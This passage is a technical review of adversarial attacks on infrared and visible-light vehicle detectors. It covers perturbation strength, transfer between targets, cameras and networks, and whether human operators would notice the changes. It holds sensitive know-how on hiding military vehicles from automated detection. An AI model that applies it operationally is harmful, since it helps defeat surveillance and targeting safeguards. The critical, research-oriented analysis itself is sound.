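Kim and colleagues' scores by object size are mixed evidence on the first point. On the FLIR images, FGSM lowered AP by 17 percent for objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels and 8 percent for the largest group. On the MSOD images, where the perturbation limit was much lower, it lowered AP by 3 percent for small objects and 8 percent for large ones. The attack computed its loss on the largest box in both cases, so any harm to small objects was a side effect.

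The effect of object size was clearer when the image was visibly inverted. Inversion lowered AP for small objects by 28 percent on FLIR and 53 percent on MSOD, compared with 2 and 15 percent for large ones. This is probably because a small warm target is little more than a bright spot, so reversing the brightness removes most of what identifies it, while a large car keeps its outline.

The second weakness is that FGSM changes nearly every pixel in the frame by the full limit, including patches of sky and road that hardly affect the detector's score for a particular car. A car of 12 by 4 pixels covers 48 of the 327,680 pixels in a 640 by 512 image, or about one in 6,800. Osahor and Nasrabadi avoided this problem by changing only the target's region. With so few pixels, however, the score can move only a little, by 0.024 in the earlier linear example.

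An attacker may do better by also perturbing the area around the target. A detector's score for one position depends on a region much wider than a small vehicle, because each layer combines information from neighbouring parts of the previous layer. Including a border of 20 pixels on every side of the 12 by 4 car would increase the number of pixels the attacker can change from 48 to 2,288 (52 × 44). In the linear model, the possible shift in the score would grow from 0.024 to 1.14. The gain would be smaller in a real network, because pixels at the edge of that region usually have less influence than those on the car.

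## Does one fixed pattern work on other targets, cameras and detectors?

With a universal perturbation, an attacker doesn't have to compute a new pattern for every frame, but the pattern must also work on vehicles and distances the attacker had no images of. Van Lier and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested this in infrared. One fixed pattern hid most vehicles from the detector it was computed for, including vehicles and distances that were not in the images used to compute it. The pattern lost most of its effect on recordings from another camera, but the detector was different too.

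### The TNO experiment

The recordings from the ATR database show seven Soviet military vehicles, a pickup truck and an SUV. Each vehicle drove in a circle at about 16 km/h, taking 71 seconds per lap, so a one-minute video shows it from most sides. Van Lier and colleagues used eight distances, from 1,000 to 4,500 metres in steps of 500, and three sets of recordings: visible light by day, mid-wave infrared by day and mid-wave infrared by night.

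A separate YOLOv3 detector was trained for each set, and all three started from the same weights, pretrained on colour photographs. The patterns came from the universal method of Chow and colleagues, which computes the loss as if every frame were empty. Except in a preliminary test of different strengths, the patterns could change each pixel by at most 8/255, or eight grey levels.

The detectors were trained on all nine vehicles, but each pattern was computed from only some of the videos. The experiment therefore tests whether an attacker can make a working pattern without images of every target. It does not show whether a pattern would still work after the detector's owner retrained the detector on a new vehicle, because retraining changes the weights.

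### How strong the pattern has to be

To choose the perturbation limit, van Lier and colleagues trained patterns at eight limits and tested them on the daytime infrared videos.

| Limit (grey levels) | mAP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
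| 7 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 11 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The measures conflict most for the weakest pattern, at four grey levels. Mean average precision (mAP) falls by a third, but recall stays near 0.70 and precision rises. Judged by targets found and false alarms, the detector does better with the pattern. For every 100 targets, it finds 72 instead of 70 and raises about 13 false alarms instead of about 27.

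mAP includes low-confidence boxes, so losing them could explain part of this disagreement, but not all of it. Suppose a detector finds 72 of 100 targets with 13 false alarms. Even in the worst case, where all 13 false alarms have higher confidence than any correct box, average precision (AP) is 0.48, and boxes with lower confidence can only add to that. The published numbers are averages over varied recordings, so the minimum could be a little lower, but 0.39 is well below 0.48.

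Mislabeled vehicles are a possible reason. If recall and precision count every box on a vehicle as correct, whatever its label, a pattern that makes the detector label a BTR-70 as a BMP-2 lowers only mAP.

At six grey levels, mAP is only 0.16, yet the detector still finds 37 percent of the targets. At seven and eight, mAP is almost the same (0.04 and 0.03), but recall falls from 0.21 to 0.04. Someone trying to hide vehicles would have about one in five detected at seven grey levels and one in 25 at eight.

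Recall also rises from 0.14 to 0.37 between five and six grey levels, although the pattern is stronger. Any pattern that meets the lower limit also meets the higher one, so a perfect search could never do worse at six. Training starts from random values and may stop at a poor solution, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Training several patterns at each limit would show how much the results depend on chance.

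Van Lier and colleagues chose a pattern strength of eight grey levels because mAP and F1 were very low at that level and because they judged stronger patterns to be more visible.

### From one distance to seven others

The distance test used a pattern trained only on videos filmed at 1,500 metres and applied it to videos from the other seven distances.

| Distance (m) | mAP, clean | mAP, with pattern | Reduction |
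|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 89.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 93.6% |
| 2,500 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 77.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 83.9% |
| 3,500 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 83.8% |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 98.6% |
| 4,500 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |

On average, mAP fell from 0.55 to 0.07. According to the paper's abstract, the median reduction across distances is more than 95 percent, but the median of the printed values is 89.9 percent. The reduction exceeds 95 percent only at the two longest distances, where the detector was weakest to begin with.

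Van Lier and colleagues randomly resized the training frames to between 75 and 150 percent, so a vehicle at 1,500 metres could appear as large as one between 1,000 and 2,000 metres away. The results at 1,000 and 2,000 metres are therefore for target sizes included in training. Between 2,500 and 3,500 metres the pattern was somewhat less effective, but the reductions were still large, at 78 to 84 percent, even though the vehicles looked much smaller than those in training.

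### From two vehicles to seven others

Van Lier and colleagues also trained a pattern for each of the three detectors using only two vehicles, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the SUV. They chose these to include a military vehicle with a gun barrel and a civilian one, and tested each pattern on the remaining seven vehicles. Each cell in the table gives mAP without and with the pattern.

| Vehicle | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible, day |
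|---|---|---|---|
| 2S3 self-propelled gun | 0.83 → 0.00 | 0.99 → 0.19 | 0.95 → 0.33 |
| BRDM-2 scout car | 0.78 → 0.04 | 0.32 → 0.00 | 0.76 → 0.24 |
| BTR-70 troop carrier | 0.76 → 0.05 | 0.82 → 0.10 | 0.92 → 0.41 |
| MT-LB towing a howitzer | 0.11 → 0.00 | 0.25 → 0.01 | 0.07 → 0.01 |
| Pickup truck | 0.37 → 0.01 | 0.51 → 0.03 | 0.52 → 0.02 |
| T-72 tank | 0.79 → 0.00 | 0.79 → 0.09 | 0.93 → 0.20 |
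| ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun | 0.71 → 0.02 | 0.74 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.11 |
| Mean | 0.62 → 0.02 | 0.63 → 0.08 | 0.70 → 0.19 |
| Median reduction | 97.1% | 89.3% | 78.1% |

The abstract's claim of a median above 95 percent is correct here for daytime infrared but not for the other two sets. In visible light, the BTR-70 kept an mAP of 0.41 under attack, higher than the pickup truck's mAP in daytime infrared without any attack.

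In daytime infrared, the pattern removed nearly all of the mAP for the T-72 and the 2S3, although they look nothing like an SUV and are heavier and larger than a BMP-2. This success more likely comes from the loss than from similarity to the two training vehicles. The pattern lowers objectness, which YOLOv3 computes with the same weights for every vehicle, so a change that suppresses the score for two types can suppress it for the rest.

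The backgrounds probably helped too. The vehicles drove the same kind of circle at the same distances, so the pattern was most likely trained on the same terrain where it was later tested on other vehicles. Van Lier and colleagues note that the recordings contain no rain or haze and do not cover all times of day. They expect the pattern to work below 1,000 and above 4,500 metres but did not test it there.

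*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes universal perturbations as generally less effective than image-specific ones. The infrared figures do not show such a gap. Across distances, the fixed pattern left the detector with about 13 percent of its clean mAP, while image-specific attacks with projected gradient descent (PGD), at the same limit of 8/255, left Zhao and colleagues' detectors with 14 to 20 percent. These figures are not enough to rank the two kinds of attack, because one test set shows single vehicles on a test site and the other shows busy road scenes. Running both on one detector would show which is more effective.

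### Is the pattern more than noise?

The trained distance pattern lowered mAP by 89 percent on average. A shuffled copy of equal strength lowered it by 16 percent, and weaker uniform noise lowered it by 0.9 percent.

Shuffling also destroys any larger structure in the pattern, such as stripes or blotches. The control therefore cannot rule out that many structured patterns of this strength would make the detector miss targets. The tests between cameras help address this possibility because they apply structured patterns, trained at the same limit, to detectors other than the ones they were computed for.

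### From one camera to another

Van Lier and colleagues took the patterns trained on two vehicles and applied each one to the other two sets of recordings. The table gives the average reduction in mAP.

| Pattern trained on | Tested on infrared, day | Tested on infrared, night | Tested on visible, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

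The pattern trained on visible images lowered mAP on daytime infrared images by 7 percent, less than the shuffled noise did. A pattern therefore needs structure that fits the network, not just any structure, to stop the detector from finding targets.

The researchers conclude that the attack no longer succeeds with a different camera. However, their test changes the camera and the detector together, because each set of recordings has its own detector. Even the day and night infrared recordings, which show the same vehicles in the same band, use networks with different weights. The three detectors also share their starting weights, which should make transfer easier, so the attack might transfer even less well between detectors that don't.

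Training a single detector on all three sets and testing each pattern on each set could separate the two causes. If the patterns still failed, the cause would be the images, and otherwise it would be the change of network.

*Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of a physical attack, comes close to this design. The team looked for one arrangement of cold patches that hides any pedestrian from an infrared detector. They first optimised the arrangement by drawing dark blocks into images, using nine detectors all trained on Teledyne FLIR's road scenes. They counted a person as hidden if the detector's confidence fell below 0.5.

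They then kept each detector and its arrangement fixed and tested them on images from four other thermal collections. Averaged over the nine detectors, the arrangements hid 58, 66, 75 and 46 percent of the people. Arrangements optimised separately for each collection hid 63, 72, 78 and 53 percent. With the same detector, arrangements transferred to a new camera and scene therefore hid only a few percentage points fewer people on average, but the gap varied between detectors. For YOLOF on night scenes, the transferred arrangement hid 37 percent of people and the specially optimised one 97 percent.

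This suggests, but does not prove, that the change of network caused much of the loss in the TNO test. A dark block over a person's chest is far cruder than a change of eight grey levels, so it should depend less on the details of an image. All the collections are also thermal, so the result does not apply to transfer from infrared to visible light.

### From one network to another

Kim and colleagues took attacks they had computed against EfficientDet and tested them on YOLOv4, changing only the network. Most did much less harm there, and two of the ten had the opposite of the intended effect. The researchers conclude that an attacker has to find out which network the target system runs and that a defender should keep it secret.

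One of the two that backfired, VAT, had damaged EfficientDet's performance with a very small perturbation. The other, DDN, searches for the smallest perturbation that fools a network, shrinking it for as long as it still works. That leaves no margin for a network with a slightly different decision boundary.

By contrast, Yu and Qi's frequency-filtered perturbations succeeded in 69 to 83 percent of cases when transferred from one YOLO-family detector to another.

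A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. In the earlier example of a linear scorer with 2,960 pixels, an aligned perturbation of 0.01 per pixel lowers the score by 1.48. Suppose that a second network has weights of the same size, but their signs agree with the first network's on only 55 percent of the pixels. The changes then lower the second score on 55 percent of the pixels and raise it on 45 percent:

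(0.55 − 0.45) × 1.48 ≈ 0.15

On a different network, the perturbation lowers an 80 percent probability that the chip shows a target to about 78 percent, compared with 48 percent on the first network. The attacker can recover the full effect by making the perturbation ten times larger or by attacking a network more similar to the first.

Yu and Qi's perturbations may have had both advantages. If their transfer tests used the same limit of 0.1 as their main test, each pixel could have changed by many times more than in the FGSM and PGD attacks of Kim and colleagues. Yu and Qi's detectors were also all versions of YOLO, whereas EfficientDet and YOLOv4 have different designers and structures.

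Earlier experiments, mostly on colour images, support both explanations. According to *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024), Alvarez and colleagues found that perturbations transfer better between image classifiers when the perturbations are stronger and when the classifiers have similar architectures. The same paper reports that when Staff and colleagues attacked detectors with targeted objectness gradient (TOG), the method behind the TNO pattern, the attack transferred better between detectors that shared more training data.

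Differences in how the studies measure success may also widen the gap. If Yu and Qi count an image as a success when at least one target disappears, their 69 percent rate is compatible with the modest fall in AP that Kim and colleagues measured. Kim and colleagues later raised the perturbation limits for FGSM and PGD until EfficientDet lost nearly 20 points of AP. They could have tested those images on YOLOv4 to see how far stronger perturbations make up for a mismatch between networks.

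### Forty-two detectors of ships

Neither infrared study included enough networks to show how similar two detectors must be for a perturbation to transfer between them. Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, tested many more, though on colour photographs of ships. They trained six YOLO models on each of seven training sets, made from three image collections alone, in pairs and all together. They then used each of the 42 resulting detectors to generate perturbations and tested these on all 42, giving 1,764 attacks. The perturbations were limited to 8/255, as in the TNO study, but each was made for a specific image, and they caused the detectors to report false ships instead of missing real ones.

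Attacks generally did the most damage when the perturbation was computed on the same detector it attacked (white-box attacks). Perturbations computed on the small network YOLOv3-tiny were the least effective, so tests that use a simple stand-in may underestimate the danger.

Perturbations from sources trained on all three collections transferred better than those from sources trained on a single collection (p = 0.03). But a source trained on all three always shares images with its victim, so the benefit could come from the shared images or from the larger amount of data. Manasut and colleagues also compared sources trained on one and on two collections, using only attacks without shared images, and found no clear difference (p = 0.22). This comparison does not separate the two causes either, because one and two collections did not differ significantly even when attacks with shared images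 were included.

They also report that the choice of YOLO model made no significant difference when source and victim had no training data in common. This finding is uncertain because the paper may have swapped the two groups. Of the 49 pairings of training sets, 12 have no collection in common. With 36 pairings of models for each, that makes 432 attacks without shared data and 1,332 with it, but the paper gives these numbers the other way round.

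Transformer detectors seem harder to fool with perturbations computed on other networks. Winter and colleagues compared recent digital attacks on colour photographs and found that they transferred poorly to transformers such as DINO. But DINO lost about 80 percent of its mAP on infrared images when Zhao and colleagues computed the perturbations from its own weights.

A fixed pattern also has no effect on some systems that do not use a neural network. Van Lier and colleagues mention moving-object detectors, which look for changes between frames. The pattern is identical in every frame, so it disappears when the software subtracts one frame from the next.

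### Why patches transfer more easily

Many of the newer transfer tests in infrared concern patches, which can change a small area of the image by any amount. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a universal patch against vehicle detectors that combine visible and infrared images. A patch computed on YOLOv5 succeeded in 57.4 percent of cases on YOLOv3, 54.0 percent on Fast R-CNN and 48.4 percent on YOLOv8. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) reports higher rates on the same aerial image dataset. Its patch, computed on YOLOv8, succeeded in 88.9 percent of cases on YOLOv8 itself, 90.6 percent on C2Former and 59.3 percent on COMO, two other detectors that combine both kinds of image.

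Hu and colleagues tested every combination of their nine infrared detectors, including how an arrangement of cold patches optimised on YOLOv3 affected the other eight. The arrangement hid 62 percent of people from YOLOv3 itself.

| Victim detector | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOF | One-stage | 63% |
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | 60% |
| Mask R-CNN | Two-stage | 59% |
| Libra R-CNN | Two-stage | 58% |
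| RetinaNet | One-stage | 46% |
| YOLOX | One-stage | 35% |
| Deformable DETR | Transformer | 26% |
| DETR | Transformer | 14% |

These rates probably make transfer look easier than it is. The percentages are consistent with a test that included only people whom the arrangement had already hidden from the source detector. For YOLOv3, 62.42 percent corresponds to 98 people out of 157, and the exact rate for Faster R-CNN, 60.20 percent, corresponds to 59 out of 98. The rates for arrangements optimised on DETR are high, including 90 percent on Mask R-CNN, but they appear to be based on only about 20 people.

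Transfer also seems to depend more on the attacked detector's weakness than on its similarity to the source detector. Arrangements made for the eight other detectors hid between 43 and 90 percent of people from Faster R-CNN, but at most 23 percent from DETR. Even arrangements made for DETR itself hid only 20 percent of people from it. If transfer depended mainly on similarity, the rates would vary much more with the source detector.

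A patch can transfer because its cold blocks hide part of a warm body, which impairs any detector that relies on the body's shape, whichever network the attacker used. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of search methods, random search found an arrangement that hid 55 percent of people from YOLOv3, only seven percentage points fewer than their own method. A perturbation of eight grey levels leaves the target's shape intact and depends almost entirely on the weights of one network, so success rates for patches are a poor guide to how well it will transfer.

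Smoother perturbations of the whole image may lie somewhere in between. *AirflowAttack* (2026) imitates the thermal texture of moving air and was tested on models that describe infrared satellite and aerial images in words. It succeeded in 54.2 percent of cases on the model for which it was computed and in 50.6 and 51.7 percent on two others specialised in such images. The paper attributes the similar success rates to broad thermal textures that all the models use. The perturbation mainly made the models worse at identifying the type of scene and hardly changed their answers about whether a particular object was present.

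## Can people notice the change, and do they still see the target?

Papers on adversarial perturbations often claim both that people do not notice the change and that they still recognise the target, but either claim can be true without the other. A trained observer may easily recognise a tank under visible grain, though the grain may make him suspect a faulty camera. Near thermal crossover, when a vehicle is barely brighter than the ground, a perturbation might hide it from people too, even if they think the altered frame is just an ordinary noisy one.

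### The evidence from infrared studies

Osahor and Nasrabadi write that people cannot perceive their perturbation and that an expert would still recognise the target. They report no test with observers and do not say which perturbation strengths these claims apply to. A change of 0.001 would be almost invisible on an ordinary screen, but their classifier also withstood perturbations of that size. If the attack's steps add up to 0.02, the change is about five 8-bit grey levels, and it is unclear whether people would notice it.

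Van Lier and colleagues judged visibility by eye. On a frame showing a scout car at 1,500 metres, they call a pattern of eight grey levels "not very noticeable" and one of eleven "somewhat noticeable". Elsewhere they describe their pattern as invisible to the human eye. They are more careful in their discussion, where they say that untrained people would not notice the pattern but trained operators might, because of subtle changes and the fine detail it adds. This concession matters more than the general claim because operators are the people the attack has to deceive.

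Yu and Qi rely on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares pixel statistics and involves no human observers. Their main result uses a perturbation limit of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. Van Lier and colleagues could already see a perturbation less than half as strong. Yu and Qi's frequency filter smooths the pattern, which may make it less conspicuous, but SSIM doesn't measure how much less conspicuous it is to a person.

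A high limit on pixel changes does not always make a perturbation conspicuous. *AirflowAttack* allows changes of up to 100 grey levels, but in one reference run the average change was about 3.4 levels and the largest about 88. The perturbation is smooth and concentrated in some parts of the image, where it looks like a faint texture of moving air. The paper supports its claim of low visibility with these statistics and example images. It also reports that larger limits made the attack more successful but the texture less plausible as a natural disturbance. A plausible perturbation does not have to be invisible, since an operator may see a warm haze and not suspect an attack.

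The detector's output can also reveal an attack. Van Lier and colleagues point out that if a detector normally reports people and civilian vehicles too, their sudden disappearance could easily raise suspicion. They suggest future work on hiding only certain types of object.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested adversarial infrared images on people. Osahor and Nasrabadi did not, nor did van Lier and colleagues, and none of the 22 works van Lier and colleagues cite appears to be such a study. Researchers who study night-vision cameras do have a well-developed method for running one.

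### Screens, zoom and movement

Whether people notice a perturbation depends on the screen as well as the image file. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, a US Army report on how well people identify vehicles through cameras, note that the same picture can look grainy on a bright screen and free of noise on a dim one. Military pilots flying at night without goggles set their instruments to between 0.1 and 0.3 foot-lamberts to keep their eyes adapted to the dark. The Army's laboratory tests used an average of 5 foot-lamberts, and an office monitor is many times brighter than that. A screen dim enough to hide a perturbation also hides equally faint differences within the scene, which makes a faint target harder to see.

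The eye is also more sensitive to patterns of medium coarseness than to very fine or very broad ones. On the colour monitor in the Army tests, 200 pixels measured three inches, and observers usually sat about 18 inches away. At that distance, the finest grain, which alternates from one pixel to the next, has a spatial frequency of 0.6 cycles per milliradian. The monitor kept an estimated 22 percent of such a pattern's contrast horizontally and 35 percent vertically. A modern flat panel shows individual pixels more sharply than that cathode-ray tube did, so the same file could look grainier on it.

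Zooming in makes the grain coarser and closer to the sizes that the eye sees best. Van Lier and colleagues advise readers to zoom in on their example images, and an operator who enlarges a suspicious spot gets the same effect. How visible Yu and Qi's perturbation is therefore also depends on whether their filter is band-pass or low-pass, which is uncertain. A band-pass filter may leave the kind of texture that people see most easily, while a low-pass filter leaves blotches that are harder to see and could pass for warm ground.

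Movement can also help people notice the perturbation. The universal pattern is the same in every frame, so when the camera pans, the scene moves while the grain stays in place, like dirt on a window. Image-specific perturbations change from frame to frame and would look more like flickering noise. Van Lier and colleagues' published example is a set of still images, which cannot show either effect.

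The adversarial pattern may also contain colour, because it can differ between the detector's three input channels. A screen that displayed those channels as red, green and blue would show coloured specks in the thermal image. If the screen instead shows the grey image from before the pattern is added, the operator sees no change. A claim about visibility is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which image the operator sees.

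### The Johnson criteria

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, looked for a simple way to predict whether an observer could make out a vehicle through a camera. Observers viewed scale models of vehicles and charts of dark and light bars under the same conditions. He then counted how many pairs of bars, or cycles, would fit across the vehicle at the finest spacing the observer could still resolve. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists the number of cycles at which observers succeeded half the time.

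| Task | Meaning | Cycles for 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something of military interest is there | 1.0 |
| Orientation | Which way the object faces | 1.4 |
| Recognition | Class of object, such as tank or truck | 4.0 |
| Identification | Exact type, such as T-72 | 6.4 |

These definitions are stricter than the everyday meaning of "recognise". An observer who mistakes a T-72 for a Sheridan, another tank, has recognised the target but not identified it. An observer who notices only a warm object has detected it.

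A formula from 1974, which Sjaardema and colleagues reproduce, extends the table to other probabilities:

P = (N/N₅₀)ᴱ / (1 + (N/N₅₀)ᴱ), with E = 2.7 + 0.7 × N/N₅₀

Here N is the number of cycles that the observer can resolve across the target, and N₅₀ is the number in the table. One cycle needs at least two pixels. The car from the earlier example is 11 pixels high at 100 metres and 4 pixels high at 300 metres, which allows at most 5.5 and 2 cycles across its height. With good contrast and no perturbation, the formula gives these probabilities:

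| Car in the image | Detection | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 by 11 pixels | nearly 100% | 76% | 38% |
| 12 by 4 pixels | 94% | 11% | 3% |

At 300 metres, people would rarely recognise the car even in the clean image, though they would usually see that something is there. A claim that they still recognise it under attack would therefore mean little. Osahor and Nasrabadi's claim is more plausible because their chips measure 40 by 74 pixels. A target 20 pixels high allows ten cycles, and the formula then gives a 98 percent recognition rate before any attack.

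These numbers are rough. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs say the Johnson criteria tend to be too pessimistic about cameras whose images consist of separate pixels. The criteria also leave out the background. Sjaardema and colleagues report a 1983 experiment in which half the observers detected the target at 0.5 cycles in a plain scene and at 2.5 cycles in a cluttered one.

### The targeting task performance metric

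The Johnson criteria depend only on the finest detail an observer can resolve. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call this a fundamental flaw, because changes to coarser detail don't affect the prediction. The flaw matters for perturbations because noise can weaken visible contrast in both fine and coarse detail. Earlier research had found that observers need more cycles when noise limits the image than when blur does, so the criteria overestimate how well observers perform on noisy images.

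The replacement adds up how far the target's contrast exceeds what the observer needs at each level of detail:

TTP = ∫ √(C / CTF(f)) df

C is the contrast between target and background. CTF(f), the contrast threshold function, is the lowest contrast at which a person looking through the camera and screen can see a wave pattern of spatial frequency f. The integral covers only the frequencies at which C is above this threshold. The square root gives less weight to contrast far above the threshold, because extra contrast helps less once a detail is already clear. For a target with area A at distance R, the model calculates

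V = √A × TTP / R

and converts V into a probability with the same kind of curve as before. V₅₀ is the value at which half the answers are correct, and the exponent is now 1.51 + 0.24 × V/V₅₀. Old values of N₅₀ do not fit the new scale, and *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* addresses the conversion for detection.

In this model, a perturbation would raise the threshold. Suppose that V is twice V₅₀ for a clean image, which gives a success rate of 80 percent. If the perturbation doubles the threshold at every frequency, the square root falls by 29 percent, and so does V if the range of visible frequencies stays the same. The success rate then drops to 65 percent. In practice the range would also shrink a little, which would lower the rate further. People would still recognise most of the targets, but fewer than in clean images.

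### How the Army tests observers

V₅₀ values come from tests with people. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs describe experiments with twelve armoured vehicles, each photographed from twelve sides. Active soldiers with experience of thermal cameras learned to tell the vehicles apart and had to score at least 95 percent in a preliminary test. An average of 15 observers per experiment then viewed images with added blur or noise, or with reduced contrast, in groups of 24 that showed every vehicle twice.

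The preliminary test is important because untrained people find thermal images very hard to interpret. Even trained observers make mistakes unrelated to image quality. The best score, averaged over about twenty people, levels off near 90 percent. A claim that people "still recognise the target" therefore has to be judged against their score on clean images, which is below 100 percent.

Scores also need a correction for guessing. With twelve vehicles, an observer who guesses is right one time in twelve. Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues, in *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments* (2010), correct for both guessing and mistakes:

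corrected score = (measured − chance) / (0.90 − chance)

Observers tried to tell apart nine kinds of people in thermal and other images, including a US soldier, an insurgent with a rifle, a labourer with a shovel and a reporter with a camera. Chance was one in nine, and a measured score of 70 percent becomes 75 percent after correction.

How often observers identify a target depends as much on the alternatives they choose from as on the camera. When the Army removed three easily confused vehicles from its set of twelve, observers identified the remaining nine more often at the same distance. A study could therefore make an adversarial perturbation seem harmless to human recognition by only asking people to tell a tank from a car, because the two are easy to distinguish.

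Averages also hide large differences between observers. In a 1969 study that Sjaardema and colleagues cite, people tried to read letters and numbers on a screen, and individual scores ranged from 50 to 97 percent. Sjaardema and colleagues criticise the prediction models for leaving out such differences. Because observers vary this much, the opinion of one expert, or of a paper's authors, is weak evidence about operators in general.

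### What grain does to an observer

Some of the Army's tests come close to showing people a perturbed image, because the researchers added random noise. The screen's average brightness was 5 foot-lamberts, and the noise's typical strength ranged from 0.37 to 2.44 foot-lamberts, or 7 to 49 percent of that average. The TNO pattern's change of eight grey levels is about 6 percent of a mid-grey background if screen brightness is proportional to grey level, and closer to 14 percent on the many monitors where brightness rises faster. The pattern would be about as strong as the weakest noise in these tests. Yu and Qi's limit of 25 levels would correspond to 20 to 45 percent, although a filtered perturbation need not reach its limit everywhere.

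Vollmerhausen and Jacobs also found that only the typical strength of the noise affected observers, not whether its values followed a uniform or a bell-shaped distribution. If this also holds for adversarial patterns, the trained TNO pattern and its shuffled copy should hinder people about equally, because shuffling does not change the strength. This prediction is only approximate, since shuffling also destroys any stripes or blotches, which could affect people differently from fine grain. The detector, by contrast, lost far more mAP to the trained pattern than to the copy.

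An old theory of vision suggests that people cope well with grain because the eye adds up brightness over the area of an object, so random changes partly cancel. Grain of eight grey levels, averaged over the nearer car's 385 pixels, leaves a typical error of 8/√385, or 0.4 levels. Over the distant car's 48 pixels, the error is 1.2 levels. A car ten levels brighter than the road would stand out in both cases. The second figure is less certain because the theory fails for very small and very large objects.

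The attacker matches the pixel changes to the detector's weights so that their effects do not cancel, which makes the perturbation the most harmful noise the attacker could find for that network. The changes are not matched to the way a person combines the same pixels, so to people they are close to ordinary noise.

### People and networks on the same vehicles

The soldiers' scores are not directly comparable with the detector's, although the Army's set of twelve vehicles includes a T-72, a 2S3, a BMP and a ZSU, which all have counterparts among the nine vehicles in the TNO experiment. The soldiers saw different recordings, taken at 125 metres and then degraded, and only had to name the one large vehicle in each image. The detector had to find a vehicle in a whole frame, filmed at 1,000 metres or more, and avoid false alarms.

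For people too, finding a vehicle is often harder than recognising it. In the Army's search experiments, an observer with a good camera and many targets in the scene typically switched to a narrower view three times before finding one. Clutter alone could change the distance at which people found a target by a factor of four. If the detector reports nothing, operators may never look closely enough at the frame to notice a tank they could have recognised.

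### Experiments with photographs

Researchers have tested people on adversarial photographs, with different questions and quite different results.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random patterns. The viewers then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers computed the perturbations against an ensemble of ten networks, limited them to 32 grey levels, and added a processing step that imitates the blur of the human retina. Viewers made more mistakes with these perturbations than with clean pictures. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength but destroys its relation to the picture. Upright perturbations caused more mistakes than inverted ones,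 so noise alone does not explain the result.

The limit was four times that of the TNO pattern. An operator usually has longer than 63 milliseconds to look, but one who watches several streams may only glance at each. The experiment is therefore more relevant to searching a frame than to examining a vehicle at leisure.

In the first experiment of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 synthetic pictures that look like abstract patterns but that a network had labelled as familiar objects. Viewers had to guess the network's label for each picture, choosing between it and a label taken from another picture. They picked the network's label 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing at random. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that such agreement is weak and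 varies greatly with the picture and the labels on offer. Unlike a perturbed infrared frame, the 48 pictures also contain no real object that a viewer could still recognise.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used much weaker changes and let people look as long as they liked. They showed two altered versions of one photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if neither did. People chose the version the researchers had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two grey levels. The effect was small, and people would still have named the main object correctly.

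That last result complicates the usual wording, because a change can influence people's choices even when they don't notice it and still recognise the object. For a vanishing attack, the comparable question is whether a perturbed vehicle looks slightly less like a vehicle to people. The experiments with photographs suggest this could happen, but they don't show how large the effect would be in infrared, where the attack pushes the image towards "no object" instead of towards another animal.

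### Why people and networks diverge

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the difference to features that predict the correct label but that people do not use. They altered small photographs so that a network mistook, for example, a dog for a cat, and then labelled the altered dogs as cats. To a person, nearly every picture now had the wrong label. They trained a second network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 63 percent of the time when the researchers had chosen the new labels at random, and 44 percent of the time when they had always relabelled a given class as the same other class. Guessing among the ten classes would be right 10 percent of the time. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell real cats from real dogs.

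Infrared images could also contain such patterns. The softness of an edge, the effect of automatic gain control around a hot engine or the traces of cropping in a chip may correlate with the label "target". If infrared detectors relied mainly on such features, different networks trained on similar images should learn many of the same ones, and perturbations should transfer between them. The evidence for such transfer is mixed. Perturbations computed on the daytime and nighttime infrared detectors each lowered the other detector's mAP by about 40 percent, compared with 16 percent for shuffled noise. But most of the attacks that Kim and colleagues computed on EfficientDet did little harm to YOLOv4. Shared features probably explain part of the perturbations' effect, and each network's particular weights another part. The relabelling experiment would be easy to repeat with infrared chips.

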